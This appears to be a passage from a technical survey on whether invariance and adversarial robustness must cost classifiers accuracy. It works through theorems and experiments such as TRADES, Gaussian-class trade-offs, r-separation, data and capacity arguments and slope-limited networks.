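Zhao, Dan and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning*, derive the corresponding bound for cross-entropy. If the input determines both the label and the group, hiding the group raises the cross-entropy by at least the difference in base rates multiplied by the entropy of the group. For example, a representation could rank the patients at each hospital with the pneumonia cases first and keep only the percentile. Between the 1.2nd and the 34.2nd percentile, a patient from one hospital has pneumonia and a patient from the other does not. For that 33% of patients,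 predicting the label is as hard as guessing the hospital. With equally many images from each hospital, the entropy of the hospital is one bit, so the cross-entropy rises by an average of 0.33 bits per image.

Zhao and colleagues find that hiding an attribute increases squared error by at least the variance of y times its squared correlation with that attribute. In the running example this increase is again ρ², because s carries no information about n. Ignoring n and hiding it have different effects on error when s and n are correlated. In the screening example, where y = s + e and the correlation between s and n is 0.5, ignoring n adds no error, but hiding it adds 0.25 because s partly reveals n. The best representation that hides n is s − 0.5n, which subtracts from s the part that n predicts. It changes by half a unit when n changes by one unit and s stays fixed, so a matched smoothness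 penalty would penalise it. A model can therefore ignore n without hiding it, and the fairness bounds do not automatically apply to a smoothness penalty.

Hiding an attribute partially can raise the error much less than hiding it completely. Zhao and colleagues give a formula for the best possible trade-off, which is attainable for Gaussian data. In the screening example without label noise, a representation that keeps all the information about y explains 25% of the variance of n. Reducing this to 12.5% raises the squared error by 0.026, about a tenth of the increase from hiding n completely. The first reductions barely raise the error because the trade-off curve is flat at the point of lowest loss, like the task loss in the previous section.

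### When the correlation breaks at deployment

All these costs are for test data from the same distribution as the training data. Suppose the coefficient on n in the running example is ρ during training and ρ′ at deployment. The reference model still predicts s + ρn and has squared error (ρ′ − ρ)² + σ². The model that ignores n has squared error ρ′² + σ². If ρ is positive, ignoring n gives the lower error whenever ρ′ is less than half of ρ.

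If the link disappears, ρ′ is zero and the reference model's squared error is ρ² higher than that of the model that ignores n, the same amount by which it was lower when the link held. In the classification version with ρ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the reference model now gets 82.7% of the signs right and the model that ignores n gets 85.2%. If the link reverses, so that ρ′ = −ρ, the reference model's squared error is 3ρ² higher. Partial removal is best when the link survives in some places and vanishes in others. If half of the deployment data is in each state, the best coefficient on n is 0.15, which a matched penalty with λ = 1 produces.

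*Can predictive models be used for causal inference?* (2023) describes the same reversal in a hypothetical example of predicting lung cancer risk. A causally constrained model had higher error than an unconstrained one on data like the training data, but lower error when the distribution changed.

Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, explain in causal terms why such a link may break. In one example, a model predicts star ratings from the text of film reviews. Suppose the training set includes only films with at least 100 reviews, and most romantic comedies get that many but only excellent horror films do. This selection makes genre predict the rating in the training set. That part of the association disappears when the model rates all films.

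A predictor is invariant to genre if it would give the same output had the genre been different and everything genre does not affect stayed the same. Among invariant predictors, the one with the lowest training loss also has the lowest loss after the shift, as long as the causal relations and the overall frequency of each label stay the same. This result holds without further conditions when the label causes the text, as an opinion causes a review, but needs extra assumptions when the text causes the label. It compares invariant predictors only with one another, so a model that uses genre can still do better than all of them if the link between genre and rating still holds at deployment.

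The causal direction also determines which penalty to use. When the label causes the input, an invariant predictor's outputs are independent of the nuisance among examples with the same label. When the input causes the label and a common cause links the label to the nuisance, the outputs are independent of the nuisance overall. Veitch and colleagues warn that enforcing the wrong condition may discard more information than necessary. A chest X-ray falls under the first case, since disease affects the image. The 33-point bound would apply if we required equal rates of positive predictions at two hospitals, but requiring equal rates only among patients with the same disease status would still permit a perfect classifier.

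Binkyte, Sheth and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that designers should judge models by their accuracy when the process that generates the data changes. By that standard, the accuracy lost on the original distribution came from shortcuts that the model should not have used. But in their own simulation of hospital readmissions, the hospital both leaves artefacts in the measurements and affects readmission through real differences in policy. A penalty that removed every trace of the hospital would discard the information about policy along with the artefacts. Binkyte and colleagues also acknowledge that a mistaken causal graph can lead a designer to enforce the wrong invariances.

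The opposing view is that much of what a penalty removes is real information that would have remained useful. *Explaining The Efficacy of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2020) provides some support for both sides. Its experiments replaced words with noise if human annotators had not marked them as reasons for a text's label. In one setting, accuracy fell by about 10% on the original kind of text and rose by 1.5% on other kinds. In another, it fell by 6.2% on the original kind and by 2.3% to 5.5% on the others, so the unmarked words had helped on unfamiliar text too.

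One reason, from the paper's analysis of a simple linear model, is that a feature that does not cause the label becomes useful when the model receives only imperfect measurements of the causes. In the screening example, suppose that the model receives s with added Gaussian noise of variance 0.25, as it might from a grainy radiograph. The nuisance has a correlation of 0.5 with s, so it now helps to estimate s. Ignoring it adds 0.0125 to the squared error, compared with zero when s is measured exactly. Using the nuisance continues to help at deployment as long as the scanner serves the same mix of patients.

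## Must a classifier that resists small worst-case changes be less accurate?

A designer can use a matched penalty only for a nuisance they can name. Someone worried about deliberate tampering cannot list the possible changes, so they want the classifier to give the same answer under every change within a radius ε. Some of those changes are in directions that carry information about the label, so the previous section's argument suggests that resisting them all lowers accuracy. Researchers have disagreed since at least 2018 about whether this loss is unavoidable.

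A loss of clean accuracy is unavoidable only when the classifier with the highest robust accuracy has lower clean accuracy than the Bayes-optimal classifier. A large gap between a single classifier's clean and robust accuracy does not establish that the loss is unavoidable.

### One reliable feature and many weak ones

*Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy* (Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues, 2018) presents a simple problem in which a classifier that resists small worst-case changes must be less accurate. The label y is +1 or −1 with equal probability. One feature, x₁, equals y with probability p = 0.95 and −y otherwise. Each of d further features is drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean ηy and variance 1, where η is small. One of these features alone is almost useless for predicting y, but the average of all d has mean ηy and standard deviation 1/√d. With d = 10,000 and η = 0.03,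 the average has the same sign as y 99.87% of the time.

An adversary who can move every feature by ε shifts the average by ε as well.

| Radius ε | Robust accuracy using the average | Robust accuracy using x₁ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 99.9% | 95% |
| 0.015 | 93.3% | 95% |
| 0.03 | 50.0% | 95% |
| 0.06 | 0.1% | 95% |

At ε = 2η, the attacked weak features have the same distribution as clean weak features in the other class. No classifier can therefore distinguish an attacked example whose x₁ agrees with its label from a clean example of the other class whose x₁ is wrong, and any answer that is right for one is wrong for the other. Clean examples with a wrong x₁ make up 5% of the data, and attacked examples with a correct x₁ make up 95%. Each percentage point of clean error on the first group therefore allows at most 19 points of robust accuracy on the second.

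Any classifier with clean accuracy of at least 1 − δ has robust accuracy of at most δp/(1 − p) when ε ≥ 2η. A clean accuracy of 99% limits robust accuracy to 19%, and 96% limits it to 76%. Using x₁ alone achieves the best possible robust accuracy, 95%, but its clean accuracy is 4.9 points lower than that of the average. The theorem holds even for a classifier built with full knowledge of the distribution, so neither more data nor a larger model can raise these limits.

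Tsipras and colleagues looked for the same pattern in MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. An ordinarily trained linear classifier gave weight even to pixels weakly correlated with the label, while an adversarially trained one ignored pixels below a certain correlation. Letting an ordinary classifier use more of the weak pixels raised its clean accuracy and lowered its robustness. This supports the mechanism for linear classifiers on digits, but it doesn't establish that a more flexible classifier would have to rely on the same pixels.

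### Errors near the decision boundary

Zhang and colleagues derive TRADES by splitting the robust error into two parts:

robust error = natural error + boundary error.

The natural error is the error rate on clean inputs. The boundary error is the share of inputs that the classifier gets right but that lie within ε of its decision boundary. The equation holds for any classifier, so it does not show whether reducing one error must increase the other.

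A classifier that resists small worst-case changes must be less accurate in at least one example, where the input is a number drawn uniformly between 0 and 1 and the label alternates between strips of width ε. The Bayes-optimal classifier makes no clean errors, but every input is within ε of a strip with the other label, so its robust error is 100%. A classifier that always answers "positive" has a clean error and a robust error of 50%, because changing the input never changes its answer.

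This loss of accuracy depends on how narrow the strips are. With strips of width w, each border exposes a width of 2ε to attack. Mislabelling a whole strip adds an error of width w but removes two borders, so it lowers the robust error only if w is less than 4ε. With wider strips, the Bayes-optimal classifier also has the lowest robust error, so robustness requires no loss of accuracy. At w = 10ε, for example, its clean error is zero and its robust error is about 20%.

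TRADES replaces both parts of the error with quantities that gradient descent can minimise. The task loss bounds the excess natural error, and the smoothness penalty bounds the boundary error. Zhang and colleagues prove that no tighter bound of this kind holds for all distributions and classifiers. In the strip example, raising the penalty weight moves the solution from the Bayes-optimal classifier to the constant one.

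### Two Gaussian classes

*Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification* (Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues, 2022) finds the most robust classifier exactly for a textbook problem. The two classes are Gaussian clouds of equal spread, centred at μ and −μ, and a share π of the examples is positive. The adversary can move an input by up to ε, which must be less than the length of μ.

Both the Bayes-optimal and the most robust classifier compare the input's position along μ with a threshold. With q = ln((1 − π)/π), the thresholds are

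Bayes-optimal: q/(2‖μ‖), most robust: q/(2(‖μ‖ − ε)).

If the classes are equally common, q is zero and the two thresholds are the same, so the most robust classifier is also the most accurate on clean inputs. With ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5, it has 84.1% clean accuracy and 69.1% robust accuracy. If one class is rarer, the thresholds differ. The attack in effect moves the two class centres closer together, which weakens the evidence in the input but leaves the base rate as informative as before. The most robust classifier therefore relies more on the base rate.

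Dobriban and colleagues plot the case π = 0.2, ‖μ‖ = 1 and ε = 0.5. Their formulas give these values:

| | Bayes-optimal classifier | Most robust classifier |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean accuracy | 88.8% | 86.3% |
| Robust accuracy | 79.2% | 81.4% |
| Clean positives it gets right | 62.1% | 35.0% |
| Clean negatives it gets right | 95.5% | 99.1% |

The more robust classifier is 2.5 points less accurate, and the whole loss comes from the rare class. If the positives were patients with a disease, it would miss almost two thirds of them. At ε = 0.1, the loss is only about 0.04 points.

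A more complex model cannot avoid this trade-off, because for any classifier on this problem, some linear classifier does at least as well on both clean and robust error. With three classes, the change can be abrupt. When a class containing 30% of the data sits between two classes with 35% each, the most robust classifier may never predict the middle class.

Equal spread in every direction matters as well as equal class sizes. Kumano (2026), in *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures*, studies simplified transformers that receive labelled examples of a new task in the prompt and classify a further input without changing their parameters. Every task has two equally common Gaussian classes with mean ±μ and covariance matrix Σ, up to a rotation that differs between tasks. With unlimited tasks and examples, and enough layers, the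 best clean weights for the input features and the weights that adversarial training produces are proportional to

clean: Σ⁻¹μ, adversarial: (Σ + τI)⁻¹μ,

where τ is zero without an attack and grows with the radius. Adding τI has the same effect as the isotropic penalty in ridge regression. If the noise variance is the same in all the directions that separate the classes, the extra term shrinks all the weights in proportion. No decision changes, and the clean cost is exactly zero. If those directions have at least two different variances, the relative weights change and the clean error rises by a positive constant. The constant depends on μ, Σ and the radius, but it is the same for every task and remains even with infinite data.

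In one example, two features have class means of ±1 and ±0.2 and noise standard deviations of 1 and 0.1. The second feature has a small signal but even less noise, so the best clean classifier gives it 20 times the weight of the first. That classifier has 98.7% clean accuracy, but its accuracy under worst-case changes of up to 0.2 (its robust accuracy) is only 67.2%. The most robust classifier gives the second feature only about twice the weight of the first. Its robust accuracy is 82.5%, and its clean accuracy is 91.8%, which is 6.9 points lower than that of the best clean classifier.

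Kumano also trained six-layer transformers with ordinary attention on pairs of image classes. Adversarial training lowered clean accuracy from 77.4% to 67.0% on Tiny ImageNet and raised robust accuracy from 27.6% to 52.8%. On Caltech-256, clean accuracy fell from 78.0% to 74.6%, but it varied by almost four points between runs, so the drop may be due to chance.

### How far the boundary moves

In *On the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Geometric Accuracy in Adversarial Training*, Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026) extend the analysis beyond Gaussian classes. They compare the Bayes-optimal classifier with the one that has the lowest robust error of any classifier. Within a bounded part of the input space, they measure the greatest distance from a point in one classifier's positive region to the nearest point in the other's.

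This distance is at most proportional to ε if the Bayes-optimal boundary is smooth, and at most proportional to √ε if it has corners. Adversarial training in effect penalises the length of the boundary, so the most robust boundary rounds off corners. Morris and colleagues give examples suggesting that neither rate can improve without further assumptions.

They bound a distance, which the assumptions allow us to convert into a bound on the accuracy cost. Moving the boundary by a distance t adds clean error of order t², by the same argument as for the decisions that a weak penalty flips. The accuracy cost is at most of order ε² for a smooth boundary and at most of order ε for one with corners. The imbalanced Gaussian example fits the smooth case, since its threshold moves roughly in proportion to ε when ε is small.

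The theorem requires inputs to occur everywhere with positive density, and the evidence for one class over the other must change gradually across the boundary. Zhang and colleagues' strips violate this because the label switches abruptly. The construction by Tsipras and colleagues is also outside its scope, because x₁ takes only two values. (Morris and colleagues describe that construction as a result about linear classifiers, which would make a more flexible classifier the remedy, but the original theorem covers all classifiers.)

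The guarantee weakens as the number of input dimensions, d, grows. In the smooth case, the constant that multiplies ε grows in proportion to d if everything else stays fixed. For classifiers trained on finite data, the smooth-case result needs roughly ε⁻²ᵈ examples, which is about 10²⁰ when ε = 0.1 and d = 10.

### When no accurate predictor is smooth

Bahmani (2025), in *A Fundamental Accuracy—Robustness Trade-off in Regression and Classification*, gives a condition that doesn't depend on a particular distribution: robustness costs accuracy if no nearly optimal predictor is smooth. The proof is a version of the triangle inequality. If the prediction f(x) is close to the label, and the prediction after an attack is also close to it, then the two predictions must be close to each other. For a loss of half the squared error, this gives

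clean loss + worst-case loss ≥ ⅙ · (average squared change in the prediction under the worst attack).

Suppose the lower bound is far above the lowest clean loss for every predictor that nearly achieves that loss. Then none of these predictors can have a worst-case loss close to the lowest clean loss, and a predictor that does better under attack must have a higher clean loss. The same inequality holds for cross-entropy if the change in prediction is measured on the predicted probabilities. A second lower bound replaces this change with the squared difference between two labels drawn independently for the same input. Label noise limits every predictor, so this bound applies however smooth the predictor is.

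For linear regression on uncorrelated inputs with unit variance, the condition becomes a threshold on the radius ε. If ε is much larger than the standard deviation of the label noise divided by the length of the slope vector, no predictor can be both accurate and robust, unless the label is mostly noise. If the adversary can instead change each of d inputs by ε, the threshold falls in proportion to 1/√d. The radius in the construction by Tsipras and colleagues shrinks at the same rate.

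In the running example with ρ = 0.3 and σ = 0.5, the threshold is about 0.48. With ε = 0.5 and all variables Gaussian, the Bayes-optimal predictor s + 0.3n has a squared error of 0.25 on clean inputs and 0.94 under the worst attack. The best linear predictor under attack multiplies both coefficients by 0.74, which raises the clean error by 30% to 0.32 and lowers the error under attack to 0.82. Scaling both coefficients equally doesn't change the sign of the prediction, so a classifier that only predicts the sign of y loses no accuracy.

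Bahmani's inequality is loose here. The two halved losses of the Bayes-optimal predictor add up to 0.59, but the larger of the two lower bounds is only 0.08. The inequality is more useful for identifying when accuracy must fall than for estimating by how much.

Lange, Marcussen and Vasilyan (2026), in *Geometrically Constrained Learning I*, separate the accuracy lost to robustness from the difficulty of computing a robust classifier. They consider classifiers for which the share of inputs within any distance r of the boundary is at most Kr. For Gaussian inputs, their algorithm finds a classifier with nearly the lowest error in this group, and the share of inputs within a chosen distance r of its boundary is at most a constant times Kr. Requiring the algorithm's output to be robust therefore adds very little error beyond the group's minimum. Restricting the group to classifiers with few inputs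 near the boundary can still add a lot of error if only an intricate boundary separates the classes well.

### When the classes lie far apart

In all the examples where robustness must reduce accuracy, the classes touch or overlap. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that real image classes do neither. They call a distribution r-separated if any two inputs from different classes are at least 2r apart, and prove that for any such distribution, some classifier has both perfect clean accuracy and perfect robust accuracy at radius r.

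The proof constructs a classifier that is accurate and resists changes smaller than r. For each class i, let fᵢ(x) be the distance from x to the nearest possible input of that class, divided by r. The classifier picks the class with the smallest value. For an input of class y, f_y is 0 and every other value is at least 2. Moving the input by less than r changes each value by less than 1, so the correct class's value stays below 1, the others stay above 1, and the answer doesn't change. Each fᵢ is also smooth in the relevant sense, since its slope never exceeds 1/r.

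Yang and colleagues then measured the distances in four image datasets. They defined the distance between two images as the largest difference in any pixel value, on a scale from 0 to 1. The theorem requires a distance of more than 2ε.

| Dataset | Usual radius ε | Distance required, 2ε | Smallest distance within the training set | Smallest distance from test to training set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
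| MNIST (handwritten digits) | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 (small photographs) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet (photographs) | 0.005 | 0.010 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

The separation between images with different labels is 1.5 times the required distance for SVHN and 18 times for Restricted ImageNet. These figures exclude a handful of images, such as identical copies with different labels. Yang and colleagues conclude that the trade-off is not intrinsic to image classification. They attribute robust networks' loss of accuracy in practice to current training methods.

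### What the distances can establish

The theorems are compatible because they make different assumptions about the data. In the construction by Tsipras and colleagues, the weak features are Gaussian and can take any value, so every combination of their values can occur in both classes and the distribution is not r-separated for any radius. Dobriban and colleagues point out that Gaussian classes in general are not r-separated, and that cutting off the overlapping parts to separate them would lead to a large test error. It is still an open question which assumption real images satisfy.

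Yang and colleagues reply to Tsipras and colleagues that the impossibility result needs a radius of at least 2η, whereas the usual radii are far smaller than the separation Yang and colleagues measured. But η is the shift in the mean of a single feature, and the measured separation is a distance between whole images, so the two can be very different. In 50,000 examples drawn from the construction with d = 10,000 and η = 0.03, the closest pair with different labels will typically differ by about 4.4 in some feature, more than 70 times the required radius of 2η, or 0.06. By the test in the table, this dataset would look better separated than any of the four image datasets. Yet no classifier with 99% clean accuracy on the distribution has more than 19% robust accuracy at that radius.

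This happens because random points in high dimensions are almost always far apart in at least one coordinate. Comparing test images with training images doesn't help, since new draws from the same distribution are just as far away. If images from different classes in a finite dataset are far apart, some function does fit those particular images accurately and robustly. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that perfect accuracy and robustness on the whole distribution requires assuming that the observed images represent everything the classes can contain. They also built networks that were highly accurate and highly robust on some of the datasets, as a proof of concept that networks can represent such functions.

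Label noise makes the smallest distance misleading in the other direction. Two identical images with different labels reduce it to zero, although they barely affect any classifier's accuracy on a dataset the size of SVHN's training set (73,257 images). Label noise alone also doesn't force a robust classifier to be less accurate. If 5% of the labels in a well-separated dataset flip at random, the theorem no longer applies, but a classifier that predicts the original labels has 95% clean and robust accuracy, the highest possible for both. In Tsipras and colleagues' example, a 5% error rate does force a robust classifier to lose accuracy, because the errors are in the reliable feature and a classifier can use the fragile features to detect them.

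*Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) treats human vision as proof that high robust accuracy is possible on many image tasks, since people label the images and aren't affected by small perturbations. But Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that people score below machine-learning models on some benchmarks, possibly because the models use fragile features that people ignore. If so, human performance doesn't rule out that robust classifiers must lose the last few points of clean accuracy.

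Training may be unable to find an accurate and robust classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* constructs a family of distributions that each have a classifier with 100% robust accuracy. One learning algorithm reaches 100% clean accuracy on all of them from finite samples, but every learning algorithm averages less than 51% robust accuracy across the family. *Nonparametric Classification under Adversarial Attacks* (2026) proves a related limit on learning rates, measured in the worst case over a class of distributions. For a range of attack radii, if a classifier's clean error falls as fast as possible with more data, its robust error cannot also fall as fast as possible.

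## Why do trained networks lose accuracy when an accurate and smooth solution exists?

Yang and colleagues found that image classes were far enough apart for some classifier to fit the observed images both accurately and smoothly. Yet networks trained to resist small worst-case changes to such images lose accuracy on unaltered ones. The training set may be too small to identify the accurate and smooth solution, the network may be too simple to represent it, or the usual settings of the loss function may lead training to a different one. These explanations are compatible, and each has some experimental support.

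### Too little data

Adding correctly labelled examples to a training set can make a model worse. *Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows how this happens in a linear problem without label noise.

Suppose the true rule is y = x₁ + x₃, and the training set contains only the input (0, 0, 1), whose label is 1. Many linear predictors fit this example. The learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared coefficients, as gradient descent from zero does, so its coefficients are (0, 0, 1). Suppose we then add an altered version of the input, (1, 1, 0), whose correct label is also 1. The coefficients on x₁ and x₂ must now add up to 1. An equal split has the smallest sum of squares, so the learner's coefficients become (½, ½, 1).

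The coefficient on x₁ has moved towards its true value of 1, but the coefficient on x₂ has moved away from its true value of 0. If x₁ and x₂ are independent in new inputs, with mean zero and variances 1 and 10, the mean squared error rises from 1 to ¼ · 1 + ¼ · 10 = 2.75.

The error rises because the learner treats all coefficients alike when it fills in what the data don't determine, while the test error depends far more on x₂ than on x₁. If both variances were 1, the altered example would have lowered the error from 1 to 0.5. Enough altered examples to determine every coefficient would have lowered it to zero. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that in both situations extra examples never raise this kind of learner's error.

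They also trained networks on CIFAR-10 subsets of different sizes. The gap in clean accuracy between ordinary and adversarial training shrank as the training set grew. On the full training set of 50,000 images, adversarial training at a radius of 2/255 lowered clean accuracy from 94.6% to 92.7%. The networks fitted almost all their training images, even under attack, so the drop came from generalising less well to new images. These results support the data explanation at small radii, though more data might not close the gap completely.

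Their remedy is *robust self-training*, which several groups had already proposed to raise robust accuracy. An ordinary model, trained on the labelled images, first labels a large set of unlabelled ones. A second model is then trained adversarially on both sets. The guessed labels keep the second model close to the ordinary one on typical inputs.

In the linear example, the unlabelled inputs show that x₂ varies much more than x₁, so changing the coefficient on x₂ would change the predictions more. Robust self-training therefore gives x₁ a coefficient of 10/11 and x₂ only 1/11, which reduces the squared error to 0.09. Raghunathan and colleagues prove that, for linear regression without label noise and with unlimited unlabelled inputs, the method never has a higher clean error than the ordinary model, and its robust error equals its clean error.

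On CIFAR-10 they used 500,000 unlabelled photographs and a radius of 8/255:

| Training | Unlabelled images | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | No | 95.2% | 0.8% |
| Adversarial training | No | 87.3% | 45.8% |
| TRADES | No | 84.0% | 55.4% |
| Ordinary self-training | Yes | 96.4% | 0.3% |
| Consistency penalty without guessed labels | Yes | 83.2% | 56.5% |
| Robust self-training, adversarial | Yes | 91.8% | 58.5% |
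| Robust self-training, TRADES | Yes | 89.7% | 63.1% |

Adversarial training alone lowers clean accuracy by 7.9 points. Robust self-training lowers it by 3.4 points compared with the ordinary model, or 4.6 points compared with the self-trained model, which is the fairer comparison because that model used the same unlabelled images. The consistency penalty also used those images but had the lowest clean accuracy in the table, so the guessed labels mattered as well as the images.

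At a radius of 2/255, robust self-training reached 95.2% clean accuracy, slightly above the 94.6% of ordinary training without unlabelled images. More data can remove the accuracy loss at a small radius, but at 8/255 about half of the loss remained even with half a million extra images.

Robust accuracy can require more data than clean accuracy. In *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018) study two equally common Gaussian classes with d features and enough noise to make the problem hard. One labelled example is still enough for 99% clean accuracy. The number needed for 99% robust accuracy grows roughly in proportion to ε²√d, and no learning algorithm can reduce it by more than a logarithmic factor.

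Suppose each of 10,000 features has a mean of +1 in one class and −1 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5. A linear classifier can use a single example from the +1 class as its weights. These weights are mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over so many features, and clean accuracy exceeds 99.9%. An adversary who can move each feature by 0.5 can move every one in the direction that hurts the classifier, so the effects of the noise add up and robust accuracy is almost zero. Using the average of ten examples as the weights raises robust accuracy to about 99.6%.

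Clean accuracy is above 99.9% in both cases, so the theorem explains low robust accuracy, not a loss of clean accuracy. Schmidt and colleagues saw a similar pattern on CIFAR-10, where an adversarially trained network had 87% clean accuracy but only 47% robust accuracy on test images, about 50 points below its robust accuracy on the training images. Carmon, Raghunathan and colleagues prove in *Unlabeled Data Improves Adversarial Robustness* that, in the Gaussian problem, self-training with unlabelled data reaches high robust accuracy with no more labels than ordinary training needs for high clean accuracy.

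### Too simple a network

A simple classifier may be unable to be both accurate and robust on a task where a more complex one can be. *Adversarial Robustness May Be at Odds With Simplicity* (Nakkiran, 2019) constructs tasks for which this can be proved.

In one task analysed by Nakkiran, the label is +1 or −1, and each feature equals the label with probability 0.51 and its opposite otherwise. With 40,000 features, the sign of their sum matches the label 99.997% of the time. The sum lies on average 800 from zero, but an adversary who can change each feature by 0.5 can move it by 20,000, so this classifier has no robust accuracy. Nakkiran proves that every linear classifier has a substantial robust error on this task. Rounding each feature to +1 or −1 before adding them up gives a robust accuracy of 99.997%, because a change of 0.5 cannot flip a feature's sign.

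Among linear classifiers that add up some of the features, using more features raises clean accuracy but makes attacks easier. The construction by Tsipras and colleagues has a similar trade-off, but its weak features are Gaussian and no classifier, however complex, can avoid the trade-off.

The amount of data a classifier needs to become robust also depends on whether it can round its inputs. In a similar problem with two-valued features, Schmidt and colleagues prove that linear classifiers need many more examples for robust accuracy than for clean accuracy, while a classifier that rounds first does not. On MNIST, where most pixels are nearly black or white, adding a rounding step to the network greatly reduced the number of training images needed for robustness.

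The extra complexity can be far greater than that of a rounding step. In another of Nakkiran's constructions, the input contains a string of bits and one small number that reveals the label. The label is also a function of the bits, but computing it from them takes exponential time. An ordinary classifier uses the small number and makes no errors. An adversary can erase that number, so a robust classifier must compute the label from the bits. Nakkiran does not suggest that such functions occur in nature, but a function could still be too hard for a network of a given size.

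Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, estimate how large a smooth network must be. They consider n training examples with d input dimensions and noisy labels, and a model with p parameters that fits the labels more closely than the noise would allow a perfect predictor to. Up to logarithmic factors, and a factor for how closely the model fits, its steepest slope must be at least

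√(nd/p).

With p close to n, the model has enough parameters to fit the labels, but its slope must be about √d. Keeping the slope near 1 takes about nd parameters.

The proof starts from one fixed function with slope at most L. For many high-dimensional distributions, such a function stays close to its average on almost all inputs, so it matches n random labels with probability only about exp(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly exp(p) distinguishable functions, so one of them is likely to match the labels only if p is at least about nd/L², which means L must be at least about √(nd/p).

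For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke take n = 1.4 × 10⁷ images and assume that the effective dimension is about a hundredth of the number of values in each image, which is 2 × 10⁵. The law then requires 10¹⁰ to 10¹¹ parameters, but robust ImageNet networks had only 10⁸ to 10⁹. They call this reading highly speculative, and it depends heavily on the effective dimension. Another estimate they cite puts that dimension at about 40, which would lower the requirement to 6 × 10⁸ parameters, within the range of existing networks.

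Later work relaxes the law's assumptions. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the condition on the input distribution, and *Four Extensions of the Universal Law of Robustness* (2026) proves versions for models with several outputs and for samples that depend on one another. *Does Order Matter* (2026) describes a result by Das and colleagues that extends the law from squared error to common classification losses.

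Even with these extensions, the law does not give a lower bound on the accuracy cost, because it applies only to models that fit some of the label noise, and the Bayes-optimal predictor fits none. In the running example, s + ρn has two parameters and a gentle slope however many examples there are. Bubeck and Sellke point out that stopping training at the noise level could avoid the need for a large model. The law therefore explains why small networks that fit their training labels closely are steep, but it does not explain why smooth networks misclassify clean test images.

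Experiments on capacity give conflicting results. Raghunathan and colleagues used a radius of 2/255 for their subsets because their smaller network could not fit the attacked training images at 8/255. *How benign is benign overfitting?* (2020) compares trained networks with a nearest-neighbour classifier on a toy problem and finds that the networks' boundaries are much simpler and pass closer to the data. These two results suggest that robustness needs more complexity than ordinary training produces.

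Training more parameters does not always improve robust accuracy. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, adapted a pretrained vision transformer to CIFAR-10 by adversarial training. Updating only 3.6% of its parameters gave higher robust accuracy than updating all of them, under each of four attacks. They conclude that robustness depends on a small subset of parameters. Setting the 5% of parameters with the largest adversarial gradients to zero cut robust accuracy from 43.6% to 3.7%, but it also cut clean accuracy from 85.0% to 29.8%, so those parameters matter for clean accuracy too.

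### The settings of the loss

Dividing all of a network's logits by the same large number reduces its slope without changing its decisions, so a limit on slope need not restrict those decisions. *Pay attention to your loss* (Béthune, Boissin and colleagues, 2021) uses this to argue that networks with a slope of at most 1 can represent any decision boundary. For two classes, one such function is the distance to the boundary, taken as positive on one side and negative on the other. Its slope is 1 however intricate the boundary is.

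They tested the claim by assigning random labels to the images in CIFAR-100, a dataset with 100 classes. A network with a slope limit of 1 still fitted 99.9% of the training images. Its accuracy on test images was 1%, as it must be with random labels, so the experiment shows that the network can fit the data but does not test whether it can generalise.

Networks with a slope limit still often have low accuracy in practice. Béthune and colleagues attribute much of this to the *temperature* τ, a number that multiplies the logits before the cross-entropy. (Many papers divide by the temperature instead.) The slope limit prevents a network from enlarging its own logits, so τ determines which examples have the most influence on training. τ matters little for an unconstrained network because it can enlarge the logits itself.

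Let m be the logit of a two-class model, with positive values for correct answers. At τ = 1, raising m from 0.5 to 1 on an example that is already correct lowers the loss by 0.16. Raising m from −0.1 to 0.1, which corrects a mistake, lowers it by only 0.10. Training may therefore widen the margin on the correct example and leave the mistake uncorrected. At τ = 16, widening the margin lowers the loss by 0.0003, while correcting the mistake lowers it by 1.6.

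Béthune and colleagues trained a small slope-limited network on CIFAR-10 at several temperatures. In the table, certified accuracy is the share of test images that the network provably classifies correctly under every change up to the given Euclidean length. Pixel values range from 0 to 1. The last column gives accuracy under one attack, so the true robust accuracy lies between the last two columns.

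| τ | Clean accuracy | Certified, 36/255 | Certified, 108/255 | Under attack, 108/255 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.25 | 40.6% | 37.0% | 29.7% | 35.1% |
| 1 | 51.0% | 43.3% | 29.3% | 40.4% |
| 2 | 56.8% | 44.6% | 23.1% | 45.7% |
| 4 | 62.1% | 42.9% | 13.1% | 44.3% |
| 8 | 62.8% | 30.8% | 2.0% | 38.8% |

The slope limit is the same in every row, yet clean accuracy varies by 22 points. Raising the temperature τ from 0.25 to 1 adds 10 points of clean accuracy and lowers certified accuracy at the larger radius by only 0.5 points. Someone who trained only at τ = 0.25 could wrongly attribute those 10 missing points to the slope limit. Above τ = 2, clean accuracy still rises but every measure of robustness falls. A better temperature therefore recovers some of the lost accuracy, but a trade-off between accuracy and robustness remains.

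Most of the advantage of a high temperature disappears with only 2% of the training images, where clean accuracy is 37.8% at τ = 8 and 33.8% at τ = 0.25. With a well-chosen loss and some data augmentation, another small slope-limited network reached 88.2% clean accuracy on CIFAR-10.

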